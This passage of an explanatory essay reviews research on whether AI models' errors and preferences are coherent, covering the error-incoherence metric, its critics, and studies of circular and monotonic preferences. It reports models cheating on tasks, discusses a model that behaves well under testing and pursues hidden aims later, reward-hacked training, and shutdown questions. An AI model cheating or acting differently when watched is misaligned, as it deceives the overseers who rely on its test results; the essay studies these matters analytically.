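Three years later Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues looked for the same pattern in what AI models do. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into two parts that statisticians call bias and variance. A clock that is always ten minutes fast has bias and no variance. A clock that is ten minutes fast as often as it is ten minutes slow has variance and no bias. For squared errors, the two parts add up:

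error = bias² + variance

The researchers defined *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction. The made-up figures below show how it could change between two versions of a model.

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
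|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Newer version | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The newer version has less bias and less variance, and its total error fell by three quarters. Its error-incoherence rose because bias fell faster than variance.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing bugs in real software, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being shut down. The researchers ran each model on each task about 30 times to see how much its answers varied. When asked one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this example because it was one of the most variable.

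The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on every kind of task when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions could lead to both longer reasoning and more varied answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the *same* question, splitting them into a longer half and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much more inconsistent.

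Giving a model more time to reason can still help. When the researchers raised the amount of reasoning a model was allowed, its accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They think the extra reasoning may help a model go back and correct itself. An unusually long attempt, however, may be a sign that the model is struggling, just as a person may ramble when they have lost track of their point.

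Averaging several attempts helps much more. As with forecasts, averaging largely cancels independent errors but leaves shared ones. For the older version in the table, averaging 30 independent attempts would divide the variance by 30, from 0.03 to 0.001, and cut the error-incoherence from 0.75 to about 0.09. But this works only for tasks that can be repeated, and it can't undo an irreversible action such as deleting a database.

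On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as inconsistent as those of smaller models or somewhat more so, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models gave similar results, but Meta's Llama 3 models were an exception on the hardest general knowledge questions. Overall, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

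Hägele and colleagues also trained some very small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got bigger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Critics answered that the smallest networks missed the target because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were aiming at the wrong place.

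*The Hot Mess of AI* originally called its measure "incoherence", which led many readers to think it covered every sense of the word. Hägele and colleagues later renamed it "error-incoherence" and toned down their online summary. In the revised version, they describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. That is a fair description of the results, and a much weaker claim than the theory that more intelligent agents are less coherent.

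### Can a model with inconsistent errors pursue a goal?

Hägele and colleagues see their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The main criticism is that we can't use error-incoherence to determine whether a model has a goal. The newer version in the table scores 0.9, which means only that most of its small remaining error is scatter. It might be pursuing an aim of its own very competently or have no aims at all. A broken model that answers "A" to every question has no goal, but it scores 0, which means perfect coherence, because its mistakes are entirely consistent.

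Cheating shows the problem more concretely. Take the lowest and highest rates in Gray Swan's tests, 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Count each run with cheating as 1 and each honest run as 0, and treat all of a model's runs as attempts at one task. If a model cheats with probability *c*, its squared bias is *c*² and its variance is *c*(1 − *c*). These add up to *c*, so its error-incoherence is 1 − *c*. That gives 0.99 for Astra and 0.37 for Flash. But the difference comes entirely from how often each model cheats. When Astra does cheat, it may do so just as deliberately as Flash. (With many different tasks the sum is less simple, because a model may always fail some and always pass others.)

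An agent with a goal may also vary its behaviour on purpose. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably because opponents would soon learn to exploit a pattern. Much of this skill would count as variance if each move were judged against a single "right" one.

Hägele and colleagues reply to some of this in advance. They say they care more about what errors look like than how often they occur. A model that consistently pursued a wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time, which would appear as bias, and in several of their experiments bias fell faster than variance. This is reasonable evidence about mistakes that tests can catch, but it would miss a model that behaved well during tests and pursued its own aims only later, because that model would make no errors to measure. The method also needs a known right answer for each task, which they acknowledge limits what they can learn about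 hidden goals.

The paper makes an exception for badly designed training. If training rewards something other than what the developers want, a more capable model will do the wrong thing more consistently, and bias will dominate its errors. The researchers don't think this applied to the tasks they used. But it could easily apply to a model that has learned to cheat because cheating earned high scores, so the paper gives no reason to expect that kind of misbehaviour to be erratic.

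Knowing that errors are inconsistent doesn't tell us what causes them either. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests three possibilities. A model may read a safety instruction at the start of a long task and lose track of it thousands of words later. It may never look for a danger it could have discovered by asking one question. Or it may fully understand the situation but choose badly because its values are wrong for that kind of case.

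These causes would be fairly easy to separate by experiment. Researchers could repeat the instruction just before the model acts to see whether it then behaves well. They could also prompt it to ask for more information. Any failures that remained would probably come from its values. The essay predicts that lost instructions explain most of the inconsistency on long tasks, but nobody had tested this when the essay was published. If the prediction is right, the inconsistency is more like the limits of human working memory than a conflict between desires, and better memory might remove much of it.

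### Do models have consistent preferences?

The coherence arguments are about preferences, so a more direct test is to look for circular preferences like the pizza customer's. A model that chose at random would have a circle in a quarter of all sets of three options, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are circular. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which outcome they preferred in many different pairs. The chance of a circle fell sharply as models got larger, and was below 1% for the largest.

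A model can say that it prefers something without having to act on it, so *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made models do the tasks they chose, such as answering one of two questions or starting one of two pieces of professional work. It tested 20 models from ten developers and again found fewer circular preferences in the more capable ones. This is evidence against the hot mess theory, at least for choices of this kind. However, several of the models had a strong tendency to pick an option because of whether it came first or second. The paper corrected for this when it estimated how strongly each model preferred each option, but the tendency is itself a form of inconsistency.

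*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used a harder test. If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should still prefer the first outcome after that outcome is improved. For example, a model that prefers a drug that eases a disease to a new public park should also prefer a drug that cures the disease to the park. The test used seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ordered from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. This gave 3,000 series of seven comparisons for each model. A series passed only if the model never became less likely to choose the outcome as it improved. The table shows the share that passed for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

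| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one, with or without reasoning, so coherence did not rise steadily with size. Letting a model reason made a bigger difference than size did, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest one without it. The test counts a single small dip anywhere in a series as a failure, so it may make the models look less consistent than they are. But it can find inconsistencies that the search for circles misses, because a model can rank a fixed list of outcomes quite neatly and still apply no stable standard when the outcomes change a little.

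These studies suggest that more capable models tend to have fewer circular preferences, as the coherence arguments predict, but remain inconsistent in other ways. The studies don't show why: developers may have trained the inconsistency out, or better models may understand the options better and so answer more consistently.

Consistent preferences may also have little effect on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to each of seven models' choices in areas such as animals, countries and public policy. The rankings correctly predicted an average of 94% of the choices that weren't used to fit them, but the preferences failed to work as incentives. Similarly, someone who always says she would rather live in Norway than in Spain has a consistent preference, but we would want to see her act on it, such as by looking for a flat in Oslo, before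 we called it a goal.
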